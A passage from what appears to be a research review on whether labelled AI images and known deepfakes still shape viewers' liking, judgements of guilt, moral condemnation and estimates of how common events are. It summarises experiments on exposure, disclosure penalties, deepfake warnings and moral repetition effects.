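where *a* is liking before any viewing, *b* sets how fast liking rises at first, and *c* sets how quickly the gains shrink. Liking peaks at *b* ÷ 2*c* viewings. If *b* were 0.1 and *c* were 0.002, for example, it would peak at 25 viewings and be back where it started at 50. The usual explanation for the fall is boredom. But a curve like this can also fit data that merely level off, so it does not prove that people will tire of a picture after any realistic number of viewings.

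The effect also depends on the material. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, reviewed two decades of experiments and found that its size varied with the type and complexity of what people saw, how long they saw it, and whether they recognised it later. In *The effects of exposure to attractive and unattractive infant faces*, people saw photographs of babies 25 times, and their liking for the unattractive ones fell. Repeating an unpleasant AI picture might likewise make people like it less.

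Experiments by Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on the mere exposure effect even for ordinary faces. In one such test, described in The Psychologist, younger and older adults saw 24 faces a varying number of times and identified each person's gender. Several minutes later, they rated how much they would like these people and 24 new ones. The researchers used methods that had produced the effect in earlier studies, but found "substantial evidence against" any overall effect of repetition. So not every picture in a feed can be assumed to become better liked each time it appears.

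### Why a label might not stop the effect

Repetition can make people view something more favourably even when there is no belief for a label to correct. This happened with Zajonc's nonsense words and with meaningless characters that students looked at but did not have to pronounce.

A label might still weaken the effect of repetition on liking indirectly, by making a picture more memorable. Perhaps people who remember seeing a picture can guess why it feels familiar and discount the feeling. If so, a note about where the photographer stood might work as well as a label. Bornstein's review found much larger mere exposure effects for things people had perceived without awareness, and in a later comparison, liking rose more for images shown for five milliseconds than for images shown for half a second. But the evidence is mixed, since Fox and Burns found no mere exposure effect for unrecognised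 items in three experiments.

### The penalty for disclosing AI

Labels can also lower ratings directly, because some people think less of a picture once they learn that AI made it. Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this penalty among 817 US adults in December 2023 for *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*. They used stock photographs and AI-generated portraits of the same 12 people. Each caption either said that AI had generated the picture or credited a photography agency. The researchers assigned captions regardless of the picture's true origin, so they could separate the caption's effect from the image's. Each participant rated three pictures, each of a different person.

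| What participants rated | Scale | Change with AI caption | Change with AI-made image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the picture | 1 to 7 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Social attractiveness of the person | 1 to 9 | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| Trustworthiness of the person | 1 to 9 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

Only the two changes in quality were statistically significant. The caption lowered quality ratings by about 0.12 standard deviations, a small penalty that the higher ratings for AI-made images more than offset. On average, people marked down the picture but not the person in it. However, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.3 points or more on the scales for rating the person, so it could have missed a modest penalty there.

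Responses also varied around the average. Participants who said they knew little about AI rated both the picture and the person lower when the caption disclosed AI, while those who said they knew a lot rated labelled AI portraits more favourably. Long and colleagues had not planned this analysis as a main test, and they asked about AI knowledge only after the ratings. But if the pattern holds up, the penalty may shrink as people become more familiar with AI.

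Sometimes the penalty extends beyond the picture to the cause it promotes. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that such images reduced support for climate action when people suspected that AI had made them. The people in Long and colleagues' portraits may have escaped blame because the captions gave no hint that anyone was trying to deceive or persuade. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, but reduced people's intention to click "like" by only 0.17 and 0.09.

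### Does the penalty cancel the gain?

No published experiment appears to have varied how often people saw labelled and unlabelled AI pictures and then measured how much they liked them. Long and colleagues showed each picture once. Hashmi and colleagues combined repetition with disclosure but asked participants only whether the videos were real.

The answer depends on whether the label lowers liking by a fixed amount or changes how fast it grows. Suppose the label takes 0.15 points off every rating, the penalty Long and colleagues found for quality, and that liking rises with each doubling of the number of viewings. If each doubling adds 0.1 points, a labelled picture would make up the penalty by about the third viewing. If each adds 0.05 points, it would take about eight viewings. These gains are invented, and quality is not the same as liking, but repetition will eventually make up for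 any fixed penalty if liking keeps rising.

The label could instead slow or reverse the growth in liking, for instance by irritating viewers each time they see it. A test with a single viewing would then underestimate the label's effect. Viewers might also stop noticing the label, in which case such a test would overestimate its effect. To find out, researchers could show people labelled and unlabelled pictures one, five or 25 times and check whether the gap in liking stays the same, widens or closes. They would also need to ask about new pictures of the same kind of scene to see whether the liking spreads.

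## Can a video people know is fake still change their judgement of a person?

Labelling a video as fake reduces but does not eliminate its effect on how viewers judge the person in it. A label should work better here than it does on people's liking for a picture, which need not depend on any belief about it. Whether a man took a bribe is a question of fact, and a fake confession is no evidence that he did. Yet in recent experiments, viewers thought worse of a person whom a video incriminated even after reading a warning that the video was fake. In the experiment that gives the clearest estimate, the warning removed about five-eighths of the effect. Some influence remained even among viewers who accepted that the video was fake.

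### A fake confession with a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. Their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a one-minute clip that looked like a secret recording in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. The deepfake put one actor's face on another's performance. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a two-minute clip in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses to eating meat. AI software generated that clip after training on three minutes of an actress telling an unrelated story.

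Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that asked them only to be aware that deepfakes exist. Both warnings explained what a deepfake is. Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, or whether someone had seen Palmer eating a burger, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Zero meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. In the first two experiments, a control group watched the bar scene with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

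| Average guilt rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.40 | −0.29 | No such group |
| Genuine video, no warning | No such group | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Warned viewers who accepted that the deepfake was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Warned viewers in the first experiment rated Carter's guilt almost one standard deviation higher than the control group did (d = 0.96). They also thought him less suitable for public office. The 52 who accepted that the video was fake gave an average guilt rating of about 0.87, the same as all 75 warned viewers, so the 23 who did not accept it must have averaged about that too.

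Everyone who watched the deepfake in that experiment had been warned, so it cannot show how much the warning helped. The second experiment included people who watched it without a warning. They gave an average rating of 2.14, which was 2.43 points above the control group. With the specific warning, the gap was 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. Among the 47 people who had read either warning and accepted that the video was fake, the gap was 0.72 points, or about 30% of the effect without a warning.

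The third experiment is harder to interpret because it had no control group. If people who knew nothing about Palmer would have answered zero, the warning roughly halved the effect, and a third of the effect remained among the 30 viewers who accepted that the video was fake. The control groups in the earlier experiments averaged a little below zero, and if the same was true here, more of the effect remained.

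These averages combine very different responses. When participants explained their ratings, some wrote things like "He admitted that he took the money", and others things like "I can't say based on a fake video". Among those who accepted that the video was fake, 54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. In the control groups, 12% and 10% did so. A known fake thus seems to have persuaded about half of its viewers and left many of the others undecided, rather than shifting everyone's judgement slightly.

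In their first two experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky may have inflated the effect by excluding anyone in the deepfake groups who could not recall where Carter said the money was hidden. This is a reasonable check on attention, but it may also have removed people who read the warning and stopped listening.

### How sure were viewers that the video was fake?

Participants rated the video's fakeness on the same seven-point scale, and when the researchers sorted the answers they combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely". The viewers who "accepted" the warning therefore seem to include some who thought the video was only maybe a deepfake. For them, some influence is reasonable. Suppose a viewer would otherwise put the chance that Carter took a bribe at 20%, and is 70% sure that the video is fake. If a genuine confession would make guilt certain, the viewer should now put the chance at

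0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100% = 44%

That is more than double the starting figure, and it involves no error in reasoning. Remaining doubt about whether the video is fake could therefore explain part of the effect in the table. This explanation fits the second and third experiments best. In those, warned viewers who did not accept that the video was fake gave average guilt ratings of about 1.1 and 1.6, well above the ratings from warned viewers who did. It does not fit the first experiment, where the two groups gave the same ratings.

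Viewers also seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Among those who read the specific warning and accepted that the video was fake, only 42%, 43% and 20% in the three experiments mentioned the warning when asked why they thought so. Most mentioned something about the video, such as visual defects.

Clark and Lewandowsky also showed the specific warning before the genuine videos. In the second experiment, this false warning persuaded many people that Carter's real performance was fake, though fewer than accepted the warning about the deepfake. In the third, it had no detectable effect on whether people thought Palmer's genuine video was fake. The researchers ran these experiments between 2022 and 2024, when deepfakes often had visible flaws that supported the warning. A flawless deepfake would look like a genuine video, so viewers might disbelieve a true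 warning about it just as they disbelieved the false one.

The general warning did not make viewers more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, yet it lowered their average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73. The specific warning convinced far more people that the video was fake but lowered the rating only slightly further, to 0.62. This suggests that the warnings worked partly by making people more cautious about judging anyone from a video. The general warning also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video, which fits that explanation. However, these two groups had only 34 and 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the warnings.

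### Were viewers treating the fake as part of the plot?

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a more serious objection themselves. John Carter is fictional. Participants read a short introduction to him, watched a fake video of him, and were then asked whether he was guilty. Some may have taken this as a question about a story in which he confesses to taking a bribe. People who watch a crime film know that the events are invented, but they still think the murderer is guilty. If warned viewers judged Carter in the same way, their answers don't show that they failed to discount a fake.

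Clark and Lewandowsky reply that nothing in the written explanations suggested this kind of confusion, but they concede that they cannot rule it out. The explanations are weak evidence against it, because people could write that Carter admitted it whether they took the video as evidence or as the plot of a story.

A second team, which included both of them, used a design that partly answers it. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain a 400-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash. It described the crash and included a witness's account, a statement about the victim's injuries, and a comment on dangerous roads from a local politician, Christian Whittaker. It did not name the driver. Most participants then watched a deepfake, presented as a podcast clip, in which a woman says she saw Whittaker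 at the wheel. A control group read the briefing but saw no video.

This separates the story from the fake, because within the story the crash happened whether or not the podcast was genuine, and participants could describe it without mentioning Whittaker. They first had to say in their own words what had happened. Other questions, such as whether the police had done a good job, helped to hide the purpose of the study. The warning was also more explicit than the earlier one, stating that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

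Warned viewers still thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty than the control group did, though less so than unwarned viewers. The reported statistics imply that the warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.76 standard deviations. The test favoured the warning, which appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, whereas labels on social media posts are easy to miss.

The objection still partly applies. Whittaker, like Carter, is fictional, so there is no truth about whether he did it. The video named the only suspect, and participants may have assumed that researchers would not show them an irrelevant accusation. The word "likely" also left room for the reasonable doubt in the calculation above, and the main analyses included everyone who saw the warning, whether or not they believed it. The design makes it less likely that viewers mistook the fake for part of the plot, but it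 does not show what they would conclude about a real person.

Spearing and colleagues also tested whether a warning works better when viewers have another reason to distrust the speaker. They first gave the woman an Indian accent, expecting British viewers to discount her accusation more because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. Viewers instead found this version more reliable and less likely to be fake, possibly because they were better at hearing flaws in a synthetic version of a familiar accent.

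In a second experiment with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. Viewers who heard about the fraud gave lower guilt ratings. The warning lowered ratings by about 0.73 standard deviations when she was introduced as a doctor but by only about 0.27 when she was introduced as a fraudster, perhaps because viewers had already discounted much of what the fraudster said. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect that the video had when viewers thought she was a doctor and saw no warning. In every group that watched the video, guilt ratings were still at least one standard deviation above those of the control group.

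The woman's reputation mattered even to people who had read the warning, which is odd. If the video is fake, she never made the accusation, so her honesty is irrelevant. Warned viewers who took her reputation into account were still treating the clip partly as testimony.

### Deepfakes of real politicians

Experiments about real people avoid the problem of the made-up story. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) tested deepfakes of the US Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the moderate Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults took part over a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political address, and others watched a deepfake in which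 Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the US Capitol, or in which Buma seemed to attack immigrants.

In both countries, participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but they still thought worse of the politicians after watching them. Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician, while opponents had little room to lower theirs. The videos did not change broader political views. Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot.

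Most of these viewers only suspected that the video was fake. The clearest test is a group that read a point-by-point fact-check of the video's claims straight after watching it. The fact-check made them believe the video even less, but it did not repair the politician's reputation. Another group read general advice on spotting false news before watching, and the advice had almost no effect.

A video may even do more damage when fewer people believe it. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat among 1,187 people in the same two countries. Participants found the implausible ones less credible, but those harmed the politician's standing more. This does not mean that disbelief causes harm, because implausible statements are usually more extreme, and an extreme statement gives people more to object to if it influences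 them at all.

Fact-checks sometimes work. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people false material that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos hurt the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced or even eliminated the damage. The results may differ from those of the Pelosi and Buma study because a scandal is an accusation about what someone did, which a journalist can show to be false. A viewer who has just watched Pelosi apparently defend rioters may have a feeling about her that no particular fact supports. But nobody has compared the two kinds of fake directly, and the studies differed in other ways.

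### Why a known fake might keep its influence

The best-studied explanation is the continued influence effect, in which information keeps influencing people after they are told it is false or should be ignored. Jurors, for example, may be swayed by evidence that a judge has told them to ignore. According to the usual theory, people understand an event by building a mental account of who did what and why. Removing a false part of the account leaves a gap, which people find uncomfortable, so they keep using the discredited part until something better replaces it.

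Spearing and colleagues think this may have happened with the hit-and-run. The briefing described a crash, an injured woman and a driver who fled. The video identified the driver, and viewers were warned that it was fake but not given another name. The team was somewhat surprised that the accusation still had an effect, because earlier studies had found that corrections often stop false accusations from affecting people's impressions of someone. But those studies typically described several unrelated bits of bad behaviour, not a single event for which people would want to identify a culprit. If this account is right, telling viewers who really drove the car should work better than a stronger warning, though neither team tested that.

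The theory fits the John Carter case less well. The video is the only evidence that anyone took a bribe, so a viewer who rejects the confession has no crime to explain. The same is true of Palmer's burger. Something else must have kept those fakes influential, whether doubt about the warning, the fictional setting or an emotional response.

The emotional explanation is that people attach a feeling to a person and keep it when they discard the information that caused it. Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, paired photographs of strangers with invented headlines about their behaviour. Thirty people in Germany saw the pairs on what looked like the websites of news outlets they trusted or distrusted. Strangers with negative headlines scored about 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale of likability than those with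 neutral ones, and the drop was as large for distrusted outlets as for trusted ones. Later brain responses, which researchers associate with deliberate evaluation, were also stronger for emotional headlines from both kinds of outlet when participants judged the faces.

These were not known fakes, however. When the experimenters asked 29 of the participants afterwards, 27 expressed no doubt that the reports were authentic. People can distrust a tabloid in general and still believe a particular story. *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* comes closer to testing known fakes, because some of its headlines carried a notice that they were disputed, though not that they were false. In one experiment, people rated faces they had seen with positive headlines as more trustworthy than faces they had seen with negative ones (9.78 against 8.60), and the notice made no detectable difference.

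In *Deepfake smiles matter less* (Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues, 2023), thirty participants saw photographs of 180 faces, each after the word "REAL" or "FAKE", and rated how positive or negative the expression was on a scale from 1 to 101. All the faces belonged to real people, so only the label differed. Participants rated angry faces about the same with either label, but rated smiles as slightly less positive when they were labelled fake (73.1 compared with 75.0).

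The title overstates this effect. Smiling faces scored 26.9 points higher than neutral ones when participants thought they were real and 25.7 points higher when they thought they were fake, so about 95% of the effect of a smile remained when the faces were labelled fake. Some early brain responses differed between smiles and neutral expressions only for supposedly real faces, but the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. Participants also judged the expression rather than the person, and a fake face can still be smiling, so they had little reason to change their answers.

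If labels generally work less well on negative material than on positive material, a fake scandal would be harder to neutralise than a fake act of kindness. The results for angry faces fit that idea and may help explain why the deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma did damage that fact-checks could not undo. But feelings about a face cannot be the whole explanation, because viewers thought Christian Whittaker guiltier after a video accused him, even though he never appeared in it.

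### What happens when people see the video twice

In the experiments with Carter, Palmer and Whittaker, each participant saw one video once. These experiments test whether a known fake can influence people at all, but they cannot show whether the influence grows with repeated viewing. Baum and Abdel Rahman showed every page five times, so their results cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the headline.

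Hameleers and colleagues did test the effect of repetition. According to Petrova, they expected a second viewing to make the false statements seem truer, as the illusory truth effect predicts, but it did not. Among Americans, however, it further damaged Pelosi's reputation. This is close to the worry about known fakes, because repetition changed how people felt about someone without making the video more believable.

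This is only one result, from one of the two countries, and it compares seeing the video twice with seeing it once. The damage had also largely faded by the end of the week. Outside an experiment, people may keep seeing a popular fake before the damage fades. No study has yet followed people who watch a video many times with a warning each time.

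## Does a known falsehood seem more acceptable the more often it is seen?

*Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2020) cites surveys in which 14% of American adults and 17% of British adults admitted to having shared news that they thought was fake at the time. Some may have wanted to mock or debunk it, but others, like some of the people who shared the Helene picture, presumably saw little wrong with sharing it. People seem to judge it slightly less wrong to publish a false story if they have seen it before, even when they have just learned that it is false. They also seem to judge the wrongdoing described in such a story a little less harshly. The differences are mostly between one and five points on a 100-point scale, and researchers have found them only for stories people had already seen.

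Tolerating a fake image is different from tolerating what it depicts. In the Helene case, someone could come to excuse posting an invented picture of a stranded girl without excusing anyone who leaves a real girl stranded.

### Publishing a story after learning that it is false

In their first experiment, in August 2018, Effron and Raj recruited 138 Americans online and used 12 false headlines about American politics, each with a photograph. Participants saw six of the headlines four times each, rating them on qualities such as how funny or well written they were. After answering some unrelated questions, they read that fact-checkers had confirmed that the events in the headlines did not happen. They then rated how unethical and how acceptable it would be to publish each of the 12 headlines.

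Effron and Raj combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean stronger condemnation. The average was 66.4 for headlines that participants had seen before and 70.4 for new ones (d = −0.26). This version of d divides the difference by how much it varied between participants. It is larger here than the ordinary d, which divides by the spread of the ratings themselves.

Belief does not explain the gap. Participants rated the accuracy of old and new headlines almost identically (1.45 and 1.43 on a four-point scale), as expected so soon after being told plainly that all were false. When asked later, they mistook a headline for a true one only about 6% of the time, and the result held without those cases.

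However, participants saw the repeated headlines without a warning and only later learned that they were false. The experiment therefore resembles a situation in which a fake circulates unlabelled until a fact-checker debunks it. It does not show what happens when people see a label every time they see the fake.

Effron and Raj ran three more experiments with the same headlines.

| Experiment | Earlier viewings | Told that the headlines were false | Condemnation of new headlines | Condemnation of headlines seen before |
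|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four | Yes | 70.4 | 66.4 |
| 2 | One | Yes | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| 3, quick judgements | Four | Yes | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| 3, careful judgements | Four | Yes | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| 4 | Four | No | 57.4 | 52.8 |

In the second experiment, with 796 people, even one earlier viewing of a headline softened people's judgement of it, though only by 1.4 points. One of the four questions behind this score was how much of a lie the headline was, which is closer to a question about truth than about morals.

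In the third experiment, 761 people judged the headlines either on first instinct or after thinking hard and typing two reasons for each rating. The effect of repetition was half as large among those who thought hard. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), but it became significant when Effron and Raj left out headlines that participants had mistaken for true. Those who thought hard also condemned all the headlines about four points more harshly, so moral deliberation might help even if it doesn't reduce the effect of repetition.

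The fourth experiment omitted the warning and asked 296 participants how unethical it would be to share each headline. Repetition made the headlines seem less unethical to share, but also more accurate, likeable and popular. When Effron and Raj adjusted for accuracy, likeability and popularity, the gap in condemnation shrank by more than half, from 4.6 points to 2.0. They take the remaining gap as evidence of a separate moral effect. But a single question about accuracy is an imprecise measure of belief, so adjusting for it may not remove all of belief's influence. The first experiment is better evidence that the effect does not depend on belief, because belief hardly changed in that experiment.

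### Sharing and blocking

People's stated intentions shifted in the same direction as their moral judgements. In the first experiment, participants imagined that an acquaintance had posted each headline, and answered on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7. They were slightly more inclined to "like" (1.73 against 1.55) and share (1.62 against 1.49) headlines they had seen before than new ones, and slightly less inclined to block or unfollow the acquaintance who posted them (2.29 against 2.47).

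In the third experiment, the difference in sharing was too small to distinguish from chance, but participants were again less inclined to block the person who posted a familiar headline. The change in blocking may matter more for norms, which depend partly on people objecting when others break them.

Effron and Raj measured actual sharing only in the fourth experiment. Participants had to choose four of the 12 headlines to pass on to people in a later study, and on average they chose 2.25 they had seen before and 1.75 new ones. Since nobody had told them the headlines were false, and repetition had made the headlines seem more accurate, this result does not show that repetition makes people more willing to share headlines they know are fake.

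### The wrongdoing in the story

Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, extended the finding from spreading false stories to many other kinds of wrongdoing. The seven experiments included 3,301 people of 55 nationalities, some recruited online and others from among city residents. Participants judged real and hypothetical business misconduct, violations of basic moral principles and everyday misdeeds. They showed a "moral repetition effect", rating these acts as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had read the same description before.

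Two of these experiments are especially relevant to known fakes, because participants knew in advance that the news was fake and judged the deeds it described. One headline in this line of research described a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, and participants could say how wrong that would be even though they knew it hadn't happened. Brady and Effron (2025) used the two experiments as a benchmark for new ones in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*. According to their supplement, repetition made participants slightly more lenient, lowering ratings of how unethical the deeds were by 3.1 points on average.

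Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether this happens outside a single sitting. They sent 607 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days, each with a headline about corporate wrongdoing, and paid them to reply with a rating of how interesting it was. Eight false headlines appeared at different rates, some every day. On the sixteenth day, participants rated these eight alongside eight new false ones. They gave the repeated deeds an average unethicality rating of 79.4 and the new ones 80.9. This difference was about half the size of those found in the laboratory. Only three participants guessed that the study was about repetition and moral judgement.

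The drop grew with the number of viewings, but ever more slowly. Pillai and colleagues' estimate can be written as

drop in points = 0.80 × natural logarithm of the number of viewings

where the final rating counts as one viewing, so the drop for a new headline is zero. Each doubling takes off about 0.55 points, which makes 2.2 points after 16 viewings. If the curve continued, even a hundred viewings would take off less than four. Seeing the same fake again and again would therefore be unlikely to turn an outrage into something acceptable.

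The experiment by Pillai and colleagues is good evidence that the moral effect can last for a day or more amid the distractions of ordinary life. It is weaker evidence about known fakes, because the researchers did not tell participants that the headlines were false, and repetition also made them seem truer (51.1 against 47.3 out of 100).

Effron is an author of all the research described so far, so results from other teams are especially useful. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) used positive stereotypes listed by ChatGPT, such as "women are nurturing". In their second experiment, participants saw 20 of these for two seconds each. The researchers then explained the harm of judging people by stereotypes, and 90 participants rated how wrong it would be to apply each of 40 stereotypes to a new member of the group. The ratings averaged 42.1 for stereotypes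 they had just seen and 44.2 for new ones. Another 90 participants rated how true the stereotypes were and gave the repeated ones slightly higher ratings.

The moral result is in the expected direction, but the statistical evidence for it is modest. Effron and Raj used a person-to-person measure, which gives an effect size (d) of 0.27. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the ratings, about 17 points, gives only about 0.13.

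### Why repetition might soften judgement

Effron and Raj suspected that a repeated falsehood feels true even to people who know it isn't, and that this feeling makes publishing it seem less bad. They did not measure the feeling. They tested for it indirectly, by instructing people to think carefully, but the results were inconclusive. The explanation also fits badly with the later results about deeds, because if repetition makes a slap feel more real, it should presumably make the slap seem worse.

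Pillai and colleagues suggest that people may look for excuses for wrongdoing that seems real because they want to believe the world is just. But in their data, the effect of repetition on moral judgement through perceived truth was less than a tenth of a point, and the link between truth ratings and moral ratings was not reliable after they controlled for other factors.

Familiarity could also reduce condemnation by making people like a misdeed more, or by leading them to assume that it is common and therefore not so bad. Participants in the text-message study rated repeated deeds as slightly less unusual, by 1.5 points out of 100, which could account for about a sixth of the drop in condemnation. Effron's earlier experiments found mixed evidence that repeated misdeeds seem more acceptable because they seem more common.

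Dulled emotion has more support as an explanation. People feel angry when they first encounter a misdeed, and less angry when they encounter it again. In the text-message study, reduced anger could account for about two-thirds of the drop. This calculation cannot show which change came first, because people who have decided that an act is not so bad may report less anger for that reason. Effron's experimental evidence is stronger. When participants were told to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion, the effect of repetition disappeared.

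If this explanation is right, labels can do little to prevent the effect. Viewers may know from a label that the stranded girl does not exist and still be less upset by a fifth picture of her than by the first. Brady and Effron's benchmark is consistent with this, since the drop of 3.1 points came from people who knew that the news was fake. In two similar experiments without such a disclosure, the drops were 1.9 and 3.1 points. These figures show no sign that knowing the news was fake protected anyone, although the studies were not designed to test disclosure, and Brady and Effron attribute the generally smaller effect in their own experiments to a different cause.

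### Does this amount to a change in norms?

A norm is a standard for a whole class of acts, but most of these experiments concern particular headlines. Their design also can't reveal a change in the general standard, because each participant judged both repeated and new items and the researchers looked at the difference. Suppose that seeing a run of fakes made people more relaxed about publishing any fake, so that condemnation of new headlines fell from 80 to 70, and that condemnation of repeated headlines fell four points further, to 66. The researchers would find a gap of four points, as they would if the general standard had been 70 all along.

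The gap shows that any leniency had not spread fully to new cases, since otherwise there would be no gap. To learn whether it had spread at all, researchers would need to compare how people who had seen many known fakes and people who had seen none judge fakes that are new to both groups.

One of Brady and Effron's supplementary experiments, with 1,003 people in Britain, found a somewhat broader effect. Each of 14 corporate misdeeds had three different headlines, each appearing to come from a different news outlet. Participants still rated the familiar misdeeds as 1.9 points less unethical, so the leniency seems to apply to the misdeed and not just to one wording. For AI images, this suggests that three different pictures of the same stranded girl might have much the same effect as one picture seen three times. It does not imply that the pictures would make people more tolerant of leaving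 anyone else stranded.

The stereotype study also could not show whether participants' attitude to stereotyping as a whole had changed, even though they judged how wrong it would be to apply a stereotype to someone new. It compared stereotypes they had seen with others, and found that they became relatively more lenient about the ones they had seen.

None of these experiments asked participants what they thought other people approve of (injunctive norms). The nearest measures are participants' ratings of how unusual a misdeed was and their estimates of how many social media users had seen a headline, both of which are closer to descriptive norms (what people think others do). Repetition shifted each by at most two or three points.

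Pictures have played only a small part in this research. Effron and Raj always repeated each photograph together with its headline, so the photograph's separate effect is unknown. In another of Brady and Effron's supplementary experiments, 807 people saw Facebook-style posts with images, but the example in the supplement shows an office building with the company's sign, not the misdeed. A realistic picture of a frightened child might provoke a stronger emotional reaction than a headline, leaving more for repetition to weaken, but that reaction might also fade more slowly. Hashmi and colleagues describe the effects of repeated encounters with manipulated content as "largely unexplored". *AI, Deepfakes, and the Normalization of Digital Harm* presents research in progress on whether repeated exposure to deepfakes makes unethical behaviour seem normal, particularly to young adults.

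### When repetition also carries other people's disapproval

Online, people usually see a viral story along with other people's reactions to it. Brady and Effron argue that repetition in this setting dulls the viewer's emotions, but that hearing about a misdeed from many sources also suggests it has become infamous, which can make it seem worse.

They tested this in five experiments with 3,939 people and report that repetition lowered condemnation in three of them. In another experiment, they told participants that each repeated misdeed had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' emotions but no longer made them more lenient, seemingly because knowing about the negative reactions offset the effect of repetition.

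Brady and Effron's result is the closest the research comes to addressing perceived approval, and it suggests that the audience's response can matter as much as the number of viewings. A fake picture that draws protest each time it appears may do little to make its subject more acceptable. It might do more if it drew jokes or applause, but Brady and Effron tested only disapproval.

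## Do invented events change how common or normal people think something is?

Invented events can change what people expect of the real world, even when audiences know they never happened. Novels, films and soap operas exposed large numbers of people to known fakes long before AI did. In Rwanda, a radio drama changed listeners' sense of what was normal in their communities. In Brazil, soap operas about small families seem to have led women to have fewer children. But most measured effects are small, and following the same characters for a year is very different from scrolling past a picture.

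### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman also used recorded lists of 39 names to test availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each list had 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. People who tried to write the names down recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones. Another 99 people said whether their list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, even though they had just heard the whole list.

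Someone who wonders whether a couple will divorce often has no list of cases to count. They may instead try to imagine a story that ends in divorce, and treat a story that comes easily as a sign that divorce is likely. An invented story could work as well as a true one. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning. The students made up the scene themselves because an experimenter told them to, so they could hardly have mistaken it for news.

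In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference. This suggests that an invented picture would not need a story explaining how the event came about to affect expectations.

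Later work supports this idea. Hirt and Markman describe the effect of explaining a hypothetical outcome as robust, and availability as its dominant explanation. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence. They took the suspect's claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. However, participants in all these experiments imagined the examples themselves. None of the experiments showed them invented pictures or tested whether seeing many had a different effect from seeing one.

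### How memories become an estimate

Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining the Future*, offer a more exact account of how an example can affect an estimate. In their model, a person who has no statistic in mind searches memory for experiences that resemble the event in question, and uses them to imagine it. The easier it is to imagine, the likelier it seems. Leaving out the people who do recall a statistic, the model is

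estimate = sum over all memories of (chance that the memory comes to mind × how well it helps the person imagine the event)

Suppose a woman remembers ten floods. Rescuers left families stranded in two of them and arrived in time in the other eight. All ten come to mind equally easily. Each of the two failures helps her imagine another failed rescue perfectly, so it counts as 1. Each of the other eight doesn't help at all, so it counts as 0. She therefore puts the chance of a failed rescue at 2 in 10, or 20%.

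Now add five AI pictures of stranded children, which come to mind as easily as the floods.

| How she treats the five pictures | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out because she remembers that they are invented | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Finds them half as helpful as real memories | 4.5 ÷ 15 | 30% |
| Uses them like real memories | 7 ÷ 15 | 47% |

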